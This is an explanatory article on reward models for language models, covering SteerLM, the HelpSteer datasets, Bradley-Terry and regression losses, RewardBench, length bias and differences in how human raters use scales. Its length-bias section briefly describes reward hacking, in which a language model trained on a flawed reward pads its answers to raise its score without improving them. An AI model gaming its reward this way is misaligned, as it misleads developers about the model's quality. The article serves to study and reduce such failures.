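# Reward models that give absolute scores: SteerLM and the instability of human ratings

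## Ratings, pair comparisons and reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Companies that build language models use these scores to train their models towards better answers, to choose among several drafts, or to remove weak examples from a training set. Annotators, often contractors of a data firm, judge responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements.

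An annotator can rate a response on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4, or make a pair comparison by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained on pair comparisons learns to rank responses. A reward model trained on ratings should also return an absolute score, a number that means the same thing regardless of the prompt, the rater or the other responses. SteerLM, a training method from NVIDIA, relies on absolute scores. It labels a language model's training text with them so that a user can later ask for a response with a given score. However, people do not rate consistently enough to give the scores this fixed meaning.

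Most of the evidence comes from four NVIDIA papers. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, October 2023) describes the method. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, November 2023) released about 37,000 responses, each rated by one annotator. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2024) released 21,362 responses, each rated by at least three annotators, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, October 2024) added pair comparisons of the same responses. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still includes a small model trained in the style of SteerLM among its baselines.

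### How human judgements reach a language model

A language model first learns from a vast amount of unlabelled text. This produces a base model, which continues text well but seldom follows an instruction. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and adjust the base model to give a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those responses. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's training software, notes that some call this behaviour cloning because the model copies its examples. Dong and colleagues stress a drawback of plain copying, which is that the model gets no information about which responses are good and which are poor.

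Reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies that information. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. They typically add one linear layer to the fine-tuned language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. Without it, as Shen and colleagues explain, training can exploit the reward model's errors.

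The common form of this procedure runs four large models at once: the language model being trained, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a model that estimates how much reward to expect. Dong and colleagues proposed SteerLM as a simpler alternative that needs only fine-tuning.

### One prompt, judged both ways

The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave to the HelpSteer2 annotators contain a small example. The prompt is a paragraph about a song by the British band Rudimental, followed by the question whether the paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" Response 1 is "No". Response 2 is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Annotators rate five attributes, or qualities, of each response from 0 to 4, and the guidelines give these scores:

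| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Helpfulness is the overall rating. A 4 means the response is extremely helpful and fully meets the spirit of the prompt, a 3 means it is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and a 2 means it helps in part but misses the overall goal. A 1 means the response is borderline unhelpful, and a 0 means it is useless. High scores on the last two attributes mean only that the language is scholarly or wordy, not that the response is good.

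The guidelines give no pair comparison for these two responses, so this example is constructed using the rules of HelpSteer2-Preference. The annotator picks a whole number from -3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), excluding 0. The annotator must therefore prefer one response, unless both are so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless.

Response 1 is better, but annotators could disagree on whether the score should be -1 or -2. The rules allow -1, "slightly better", only for pairs that do not differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. Response 2 never says yes or no. A strict annotator would count that as a failure to follow instructions and choose -2, while a more lenient one would treat it as a matter of style and choose -1, since the rules favour the shorter answer when all else is equal.

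Ratings of 4 and 3 show which response is better and also that both are good. A comparison score of -1 gives the order and a rough strength of preference, but it could describe two excellent responses or two poor ones. However, ratings tie easily because the scale has only five levels. In an example from the HelpSteer guidelines, three responses summarise a passage about blue light in computer screens. One merely copies the opening sentence and gets a helpfulness rating of 0. The other two both get a 4, so if one is slightly better, the helpfulness ratings don't record it, whereas a forced comparison would have put them in order.

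Wang and colleagues chose ratings for HelpSteer partly because the number of ratings grows linearly with the number of responses per prompt, while the number of possible comparisons grows quadratically. Four responses need four ratings but make six pairs, and ten responses make 45. Ratings save less work if annotators compare only some of the pairs, and they save none with two responses per prompt, the number in HelpSteer2.

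### The Bradley-Terry loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For pair comparisons the standard choice comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

`loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)`

Here r_chosen is the reward model's score for the response the annotators preferred, and r_rejected is its score for the other. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, that value is the probability that a person prefers the chosen response. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the annotators' choice.

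| Gap (r_chosen - r_rejected) | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The loss falls as the model scores the preferred response further above the other, with diminishing returns. Widening the gap from 0 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.57, while widening it from 2 to 4 lowers it by only about 0.11. The loss is large when a pair is in the wrong order, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong have the most influence on training.

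The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Scores of 4 and 3 produce the same loss as scores of -20 and -21, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt (a prompt offset) changes nothing. The loss also never reaches zero, so it sets no upper limit on how far apart the scores may move. Wang and colleagues report that their best Bradley-Terry model gave the responses in one benchmark scores between -33.50 and 2.654. Such scores can't be read as ratings like "mostly helpful". A regression reward model learns to predict ratings by minimising squared error, so it would incur a large loss for predicting -20 where the annotators wrote 4.

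The basic formula also doesn't account for how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to include strength, with m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version, `-log sigmoid(gap - m)`, requires a wider gap for a stronger preference to reach the same loss. The scaled version, `-m log sigmoid(gap)`, counts each preference as if it appeared m times in the data. For a pair with a gap of 2 that annotators marked "much better", the margin loss is 1.31, because the gap is less than 3, and the scaled loss is 0.38. Both versions still depend only on the difference between two scores, so neither fixes where a score falls on a scale.

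Many projects use Bradley-Terry models. In slides about their paper, Wang and colleagues give OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Their examples of regression models are NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B Reward and RLHFlow's ArmoRM.

### What an absolute score promises

A ranking of responses is enough for many purposes, but absolute scores are more useful for filtering training data. Suppose a training set holds ten responses to each prompt. With a ranking, a developer can keep the best response to each prompt, but that response may still be bad. With absolute scores, the developer can keep every response that scores above 3 and drop the prompt if none do. Wang and colleagues recommend regression reward models for filtering for this reason. SteerLM depends on absolute scores even more, because a label such as "helpfulness:4" appears beside thousands of unrelated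 prompts, and a language model can learn little from it unless the 4 means roughly the same thing each time.

Anyone who treats a score as absolute makes three promises about it.

The score means the same thing across prompts. A response with a 4 is better than one with a 2, even if one answers a question about a song and the other plans a holiday. Wang and colleagues explicitly claim this for the regression models in *HelpSteer2*. "Better" can only mean that the response meets its own prompt more fully, since the one-word answer "No" earned a 4 in the example above and a fine essay could earn no more.

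An absolute score should mean the same thing whichever rater gives it. Dong and colleagues concede that human ratings fall short of this, because some annotators are stricter than others about giving full marks.

The score also means the same thing over time. A rater gives the same response the same score in the first hour and the last, after a run of poor responses or strong ones, and whether it appears alone or next to another response.

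A pair comparison by one annotator does not require scores to mean the same thing across prompts, annotators and time, because the same person judges both responses to the same prompt at the same moment. For example, a severe rater might always score one point below a colleague. If both rate the two responses about the song, the severe rater gives them 3 and 2 and the colleague gives them 4 and 3, so both rank Response 1 higher. If the severe rater sees only Response 1 and the colleague sees only Response 2, both give a 3 and the ranking is lost. If the raters were two points apart, the ranking would reverse. Comparisons do not remove honest disagreement, since two annotators may want different things from an answer and so pick different winners.

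The later sections examine whether each promise holds. They start with differences between raters and drift within one rater, then explain how SteerLM works before turning to comparison across prompts.

### What RewardBench measures

Researchers in this area mostly judge a reward model by RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores both responses and passes the task if it scores the chosen one higher. The tasks fall into four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one, Safety pairs a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies, and Reasoning pairs correct mathematics or code with incorrect. The overall score is the mean of the four category accuracies, so random guessing would score about 50%.

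A model that predicts five attributes must combine them into one number before it can rank responses. For their 70-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues weighted helpfulness by 0.65, correctness by 0.8, coherence by 0.45, complexity by 0.55 and verbosity by -0.4. Applied to the annotators' ratings of the two responses about the song, these weights give 7.6 for "No" and 6.7 for the full sentence, which is the right order. Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights. If they searched on the benchmark itself, as seems likely, the published accuracy is slightly too high.

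Every RewardBench task compares responses to the same prompt, so the benchmark cannot test whether absolute scores mean the same thing across prompts, as they are meant to. A model could add 50 to every score for one prompt and subtract 50 from every score for the next without changing its accuracy on the benchmark.

Another weakness is that some of the Chat-Hard tasks take their correct answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, instead of from people. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came within 2.2 percentage points of a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the parts with human answers, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts with GPT-4's answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rival had been trained on data that GPT-4 judged. They were defending their own model, but the difference between the two sets of tasks fits that explanation.

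The HelpSteer2 model led the benchmark with 92.0% on 12 June 2024, and the HelpSteer2-Preference model led more than 140 others with 94.1% on 1 October 2024. These scores remain useful for comparing training methods that the same team ran on the same data, but they do not show which reward models are strongest in 2026.

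## Training a model to predict a score, and what its attributes measure

A regression reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Wang and colleagues built two for HelpSteer2, one from Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 with 340 billion.

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. The model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the end of the response can reflect the whole prompt and response. As in other reward models, a final linear layer takes this hidden state as input, but here it computes five weighted sums, one per attribute, instead of a single score.

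The five sums have separate weights but share one hidden state, so whatever the model extracts from the text to predict one attribute is also available for predicting the other four.

### A worked training step

Training compares the five predictions with the annotators' ratings, which serve as labels. The loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences over the five attributes. Suppose the model makes these predictions for one response:

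| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Label | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared error | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 2.06, and dividing by five gives a loss of 0.412. The one-point error on correctness makes up almost half of the total, while the 0.1 error on verbosity adds only 0.01. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the first four predictions and slightly lower the fifth.

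Based on the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues publish, a model that ignored the response and always predicted the average rating for each attribute would have a loss of about 0.94 over the whole dataset. Helpfulness and correctness would account for more than two-thirds of that loss, because their ratings vary far more than those of the other attributes. A model can therefore reduce the loss most by predicting these two well, even though the loss counts all five attributes equally.

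Wang and colleagues went through the training data twice in batches of 128 responses, making fewer than 320 updates. They tried five learning rates for each model and kept the version with the lowest loss on responses held back from training.

Squared error also affects how to read a prediction. If a response seems equally likely to earn a 4 or a 2, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 3, even though no annotator would give a 3. A predicted 3 can therefore mean "mostly helpful" or "either excellent or mediocre". For the same reason, predictions tend to be closer to the average than the ratings are. A linear layer can output values outside the range from 0 to 4, but Wang and colleagues report that predictions typically stay within it.

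### Other ways to produce a score

SteerLM's original attribute prediction model wrote its scores as text. Wang and colleagues switched to a regression layer for HelpSteer because they found it worked better. One likely reason is that the usual loss for text depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how far the other possible scores are from the correct one.

Suppose the label is 4 and two models each give the token "4" a probability of 0.5. The first model puts the remaining probability on "3" and the second puts it on "0". Both have a text loss of 0.69, although "0" is much further from the label than "3". If each model instead output the average of its digits, weighted by probability, the outputs would be 3.5 and 2.0, with squared errors of 0.25 and 4.

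A language-model judge can use the same average. The judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response, say from 0 to 4. A program reads the probability the model gives each digit and computes the expected value, rather than having the model write a single digit. Probabilities of 0.1 for "2", 0.5 for "3" and 0.4 for "4" give a score of 3.3. This breaks many of the ties that whole digits would leave, and it needs no training on ratings. But what the judge rates as a 3 depends on its instructions and general training, so its scores may not match how any group of annotators uses the scale.

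A third method, ordinal regression, uses the order of the rating levels without assuming that they are evenly spaced. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between ordinary users and a chatbot. A language model classified each user's next message as a reaction to the previous response. Dropping the neutral reactions left about 186,000 responses, with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) through 2 (the user corrects an error) and 3 (positive engagement) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Squared error would treat the step from rejection to correction as equal to the step from correction to engagement, though nobody knows whether it is.

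Their reward model, also called WildReward, instead estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the three correct answers. If the estimates are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, the loss is 0.63 when the true label is 3, 1.48 when it is 4 and 4.96 when it is 1. Larger errors therefore produce a larger loss, as they do with squared error.

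To get a single score, Peng and colleagues add 1 to the sum of the three probabilities, which gives 3.05 here. This is the expected label, and calculating it assumes that the labels are evenly spaced. Ordinal regression avoids that assumption during training, but the final score still depends on it.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the gap between two scores predicted how likely the model was to have ranked the pair correctly. They fitted a curve to convert gaps into probabilities. For WildReward, the predicted probabilities differed from the model's accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, an open regression model. The two models were trained on different data and started from different language models, so the ordinal loss may explain only part of the difference.

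The labels matter at least as much as the loss, because a reward model trained on users' reactions learns to predict those reactions, including unfair ones. Users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and fix about 572 such labels. Without this step, the smaller of their two models preferred the correct refusal in only 28.5% of test pairs, instead of 90.4%.

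*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies ordinal regression to pairwise comparisons that record how strongly one response is preferred, such as those on the scale from -3 to 3 in HelpSteer2-Preference. The model estimates the level of preference from the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to both scores for a prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so this version teaches the model how large the gap should be but does not give a single score a fixed meaning.

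### Using scores without pairs

Filtering training data by a score threshold takes little computation, because scoring a response takes about as much as generating one token. But predicted scores bunch towards the average, so a high cutoff removes more good responses than you would expect from the rating guidelines. In the worked example, annotators gave the response a 4 for helpfulness and the model predicted 3.2, so a cutoff of 3.5 on predicted scores would discard a response that the same cutoff on ratings would keep.

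In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This only requires scores that rank responses to the same prompt correctly, so a Bradley-Terry model can provide them too.

To train language models, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five predictions into one score, with the same weights as on RewardBench:

`combined score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence`

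The response in the worked example scores 2.08 + 2.40 + 1.62 = 6.10, out of a possible 7.6. Although the predictions come from ratings, Wang and colleagues used pair comparisons to choose the weights, picking those that best separated the chosen from the rejected responses on RewardBench prompts.

For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues normalised the combined score by subtracting the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean is 5.87, based on the published average ratings. The standard deviation is about 2 if correctness and coherence are about as closely related as helpfulness and coherence. A score of 6.10 then becomes a reward of about 0.1, a perfect 7.6 becomes about 0.9, and a score of 0 becomes about -3.

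Normalisation applies the same formula to every response, so it keeps them in the same order, even across prompts. It sets the size of the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. If rewards were ten times larger, the same penalty would have a tenth of the effect.

Wang and colleagues also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. To turn their ratings into pairs, they used the response with the higher helpfulness rating for each HelpSteer2 prompt as the chosen one. Discarding ties removed nearly three in ten prompts and left 7,221 training pairs.

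They then ran a second stage on 20,000 other prompts. The language model wrote ten responses to each, the reward model scored them, and the responses with the highest and lowest combined scores formed a pair. Neither stage of DPO used the reward model's absolute scale.

### Are the attributes separate?

A model with five outputs appears to give five pieces of information about a response. How much it really gives depends on how closely the annotators' ratings move together. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Wang and colleagues report these correlations with helpfulness:

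| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Response length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

Squaring the correlation between two ratings gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness, so for most responses the two ratings measure nearly the same thing. Swapping their weights changes the combined score in the worked example only from 6.10 to 6.13.

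The original HelpSteer shows the same pattern. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%. Wang and colleagues present the 73.0% as evidence that the four attributes capture what makes a response helpful, but three of the four contribute almost nothing beyond correctness. Their contributions are each statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even tiny effects can be.

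Part of the overlap is surely real, because a wrong answer to a factual question is rarely helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness came to matter more in HelpSteer2 because stronger language models wrote the responses. Nearly all of the responses were coherent, with an average coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4, which left correctness as the main difference between good and bad ones. The narrow range of coherence ratings also helps explain why their correlation with helpfulness fell.

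The halo effect is another possible cause. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines it, in human rating, as a rater's overall impression influencing the ratings of specific qualities. For example, an annotator who likes a response might give it a 4 for correctness without checking every fact. This could affect HelpSteer2 because the same person rated all five attributes of a response.

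Language models can make a similar mistake. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes a test in which a language model assessed business models. Its assessments shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when a sentence in the prompt named a famous investor or entrepreneur, rather than an unknown person, as a backer of the business. The test shows that a good impression from irrelevant information can affect a specific judgement, but it involved no human raters, so it cannot show how large the halo effect is in HelpSteer2.

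The low correlation for verbosity does not rule out a halo either. A high verbosity rating is not praise, so an annotator who likes a response has no reason to raise or lower that rating. A better test would have a different group of annotators rate each attribute. If the correlation between helpfulness and correctness then fell well below 0.94, the halo effect would be a likely reason.

Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on these ratings learns the overlap. This may be why a model that predicts only helpfulness does at least as well on RewardBench as one that predicts all five attributes.

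### Learned weights in ArmoRM

The combined score gives correctness the same weight whether the prompt is a maths problem or a request for help with a crime. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, thought fixed weights too rigid and built ArmoRM, which chooses the weights for each prompt. (They are a different team from NVIDIA's.)

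ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on pairwise comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze this model and trained only a linear layer on top to predict 19 attributes from eight datasets. They could therefore compute the hidden states once, save them, and fit the layer on a CPU.

A second, small network then takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, a refusal might score 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness. If the prompt is dangerous, the network might give safety a weight of 0.8, helpfulness 0.2 and the other attributes 0, for a total score of 0.84. If the prompt is harmless, weights of 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness would give the same refusal only 0.28.

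Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the weighting network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of pair comparisons. On a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for NVIDIA's much larger 340-billion-parameter model. The comparison shows that the whole design works well, but not how much of the gain comes from the 19 ratings and how much from the new weights.

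ArmoRM stands for "Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model", but its final score is not absolute in the same way as its 19 predictions. The weights change with the prompt, so equal totals for two prompts can measure different things, and the loss used to train the weights depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The size of the score also has no obvious meaning. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, reports that two responses typically differ by 0.02 to 0.10 under ArmoRM and by 4 to 10 under Skywork-Reward, a Bradley-Terry model.

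### Does predicting verbosity prevent length bias?

Longer responses often contain more useful information, so people often prefer them. A reward model can learn from this preference to reward length itself, and a language model trained on its scores will then pad its answers. This is a common form of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the responses. Wang and colleagues argue that their regression models are less prone to this than Bradley-Terry models because the regression models learn to predict verbosity explicitly, and so should be able to distinguish it from quality.

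The helpfulness output can reward length even when another output measures verbosity. All five outputs are computed from the same hidden state, and the helpfulness output will use anything in it that predicts helpfulness ratings, including length if annotators rated long responses higher. HelpSteer2 offers some protection because its annotators mostly did not favor long responses, as the correlation of 0.06 shows. A developer can also subtract the verbosity prediction from the total, as Wang and colleagues did on RewardBench, but they left verbosity out of the score they used for training.

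ArmoRM predicts verbosity as one of its 19 attributes, but this did not keep length out of the other scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the other predictions were still highly correlated with the verbosity prediction, so they had to subtract a multiple of it from each of them, choosing the multiple so that the correlation fell to zero on a reference dataset. Some of ArmoRM's training ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people, which may have made the problem worse.

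Zero correlation with length may also be the wrong target. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, and sometimes ask for it, so a good reward model might favour somewhat longer responses. A fairer test separates padding from content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes one in which language-model judges compare a response with a longer version that adds nothing, and a complete response with a shortened one. Three of the five judges favoured the padded versions, but they also identified the complete response in 88% to 100% of cases.

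Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test on five reward models, none of which was a SteerLM-style regression model. For each of a set of school maths problems, they had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five failed. The oldest favoured the padded answers, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes so much that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

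Fein and colleagues then averaged the hidden states of the padded answers, subtracted the average for the short ones, and removed the resulting direction from the hidden state before passing it to the last layer. This greatly reduced the bias without lowering overall accuracy. The result bears on NVIDIA's argument because these models had no verbosity output, yet their hidden states already contained a usable measure of verbosity. The models differed in how their final scores used that measure.

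Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of attribute ratings in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained several small reward models, used each one for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, and scored the results with a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. One method, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length. When ODIN was used for reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell, so separating length from quality was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

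Adding the HelpSteer2 attributes worked better. The best results came from a model trained on both pair comparisons and attribute ratings, computing both outputs from the same hidden state. With this model, responses kept improving under both methods. The larger reward model that judged them was also trained on preferences and might share some of their biases. The comparison still favours using several attributes, though it does not show that verbosity in particular helped.

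In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by regression on HelpSteer2 ratings alone. It scored 52.0%, barely above chance, on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct response when style and length may mislead it. Joint training with 40,000 pair comparisons raised the score of the model's attribute outputs to 64.4%. The jointly trained model scores each response by the plain average of its attributes, which counts verbosity as a good quality. If Zhang and colleagues averaged the regression model's outputs in the same way, the scoring rule favoured long answers, so 52.0% may understate what the model could achieve with better attribute weights.

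In NVIDIA's own training runs, responses grew longer with a Bradley-Terry model as the reward but not with the regression model. Reinforcement learning with the regression model left the average response almost unchanged, going from 1,514 characters to 1,497. In later work, Wang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, and responses grew from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with one learning algorithm and to 2,200 with another. However, the two projects started from different language models, and the second algorithm raised the reward much further. Its responses also won far more often in a comparison that corrects for length, so some of the extra text was probably useful.

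Results in *PIKA* (2025) show that length can influence a reward model's scores without dominating them. Across 5,000 prompts with five responses each, a reward model gave its highest score to the longest response 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, several times the 0.085 correlation between length and human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, although the two correlations were measured on different responses.

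The hardest part of RM-Bench, where style and length mislead the most, gives the clearest comparison between published models. Peng and colleagues report 55.8% for ArmoRM, which is better than five of the seven other established reward models they tested but only a little above chance. WildReward, which has no verbosity output, reached 69.7%. Peng and colleagues attribute its higher score to its labels, because real users complain when a long answer is wrong. Their explanation is plausible, though untested. Like ArmoRM's trouble with verbosity, it suggests that protection against length bias depends more on what the raters reward than on how many attributes the model predicts.

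## Why raters use the same scale differently

Two people can agree on how good each response is and still give different ratings because they use the scale differently. A regression reward model trained on both sets of ratings fits these differences as if they were differences in quality.

Raters differ in severity, spread and cut points. A severe rater scores everything lower than a colleague would, by a constant amount. Spread is how much of the scale a rater uses. One rater keeps nearly all ratings between 1 and 3, while another ranges from 0 to 4. Cut points are the levels of quality at which a rater moves from one rating to the next. Two raters might agree on everything up to a 3 but disagree about what earns a 4.

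These differences persist even among trained professionals. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports on professional raters of machine translation who had the same training and scored about the same number of segments from each system, so their average scores should have been similar. Instead, the averages ranged up to 20% above or below the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. The raters only marked errors as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, saw similar gaps with the same method and suspect that raters differ mainly in harshness, since one may call an error minor and another major. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that annotators who scored the same translations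 on a slider from 0 to 100 used the range very differently.

### Two numbers for each rater

A simple model describes rater j with two numbers:

`rating = a_j + b_j × quality + noise`

The shift a_j is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. The slope b_j is how much the rating changes with quality, so a rater with a small slope gives similar ratings to responses that differ widely in quality. Noise covers whatever changes from one rating to the next, such as a misread sentence. A rater with a shift of 0 and a slope of 1 reports the quality plus noise.

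Suppose two raters have a slope of 1 and no noise, and each rates one response:

| | Quality | Rater | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | Severe (a = -1) | 2 |
| Response B | 2 | Lenient (a = +1) | 3 |

Response A is better, but the pooled ratings rank Response B higher. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to prefer whatever distinguishes B from A. Over thousands of responses, such errors partly cancel, unless severe raters happen to rate more of one kind of response.

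*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI emotional companionship, contains an example of this, although its raters are language models. On English conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave scores 0.48 points above the judges' average, GPT-5.1 almost exactly at the average, and Claude Opus 4.8 0.47 points below it. One way to rank the systems is to average each system's scores, leaving out any judge from the same model family. This excluded the most severe judge from Claude Opus 4.8's average, raising it by about 0.23 points. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing because one of its two remaining judges was lenient and the other was severe by nearly the same amount. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on this average but third after a correction for judge severity.

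The shift measures severity properly only when raters have equal slopes. A rater with a shift of 1 and a slope of 0.5 gives a useless response a 1 and a perfect one a 3, so the rater is lenient at the bottom of the scale and severe at the top. Comparing raters' scores at a typical level of quality is fairer.

### What a comparison cancels

If the same rater judges both responses, the difference between the two ratings is:

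`difference = b_j × (quality A - quality B) + (noise A - noise B)`

The shift cancels out, so the severe and the lenient rater would both prefer Response A. The slope remains, but a positive slope cannot change which response a rater prefers. It can change how strong the preference is, so a rater with a narrow spread might write "slightly better" where another writes "much better".

Noise does not cancel when one rating is subtracted from another. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and a rater with a slope of 1 would put the two responses in the wrong order 24% of the time. This calculation assumes two separate ratings, so a rater who sees both responses side by side may be more consistent.

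Differences in taste do not cancel either. The model cannot represent them because it gives each response a single quality value for all raters.

### Different cut points

The simple model treats the levels of a rating scale as evenly spaced, but *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) points out that nothing guarantees this. An ordinal model of raters drops the assumption, as does WildReward's training. In an ordinal model, a rater perceives quality on a continuous scale, which cut points divide into levels, and reports the level that the perceived quality falls in. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure uses the ratings to estimate both the cut points and the effects a researcher wants to measure.

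Cut points that vary by rater can describe differences that a shift and a slope cannot. Suppose two raters both start giving a 1 at a quality of 0.5, a 2 at 1.5 and a 3 at 2.5, but one starts giving a 4 at 3.5 and the other at 3.9. They agree on responses of quality 2.0 and 3.0, but the first gives a response of quality 3.7 a 4 and the second gives it a 3. A shift or a slope that raised the second rater's top cut point would also move the others. A developer who trains only on responses rated 4 would lose those of quality 3.5 to 3.9 that the stricter rater scored.

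An ordinal model can also show that a scale has more levels than raters can use. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) examines a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions. The collection's developers merged the genocide question's five original answers into two after finding that the human raters' cut points did not work as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine language models the original five-level question about violence. The models agreed closely with one another, but their cut points were out of order, which shows that raters can agree well on a scale whose levels do not work.

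### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction is to subtract a rater's mean from each of their scores and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations a rating lies above or below the rater's average.

Under the simple model, a rater's mean score is a_j plus b_j times the average quality of the responses they saw. If noise is small, the standard deviation of their scores is b_j times the standard deviation of the responses' quality. Subtracting the rater's mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation removes both a_j and b_j, but the results are comparable across raters only if the raters saw responses of similar quality. Suppose two perfectly accurate raters score three responses each, one with qualities of 2, 3 and 4 and the other with qualities of 0, 1 and 2. After standardising, both sets of scores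 become -1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a response of quality 4 ties with one of quality 2.

*ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, avoids much of this problem. For each question, its raters saw five candidate answers, one from each source being compared, so every source contributed equally to every rater's average.

The annual WMT machine translation evaluations used z-scores under looser conditions. Knowles and Lo describe how organisers in 2019 began giving annotators whole documents and stopped trying to include every translation system in each batch. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) ran simulations on real data from the evaluations and found that including one very good or very bad system could change the ranking of others.

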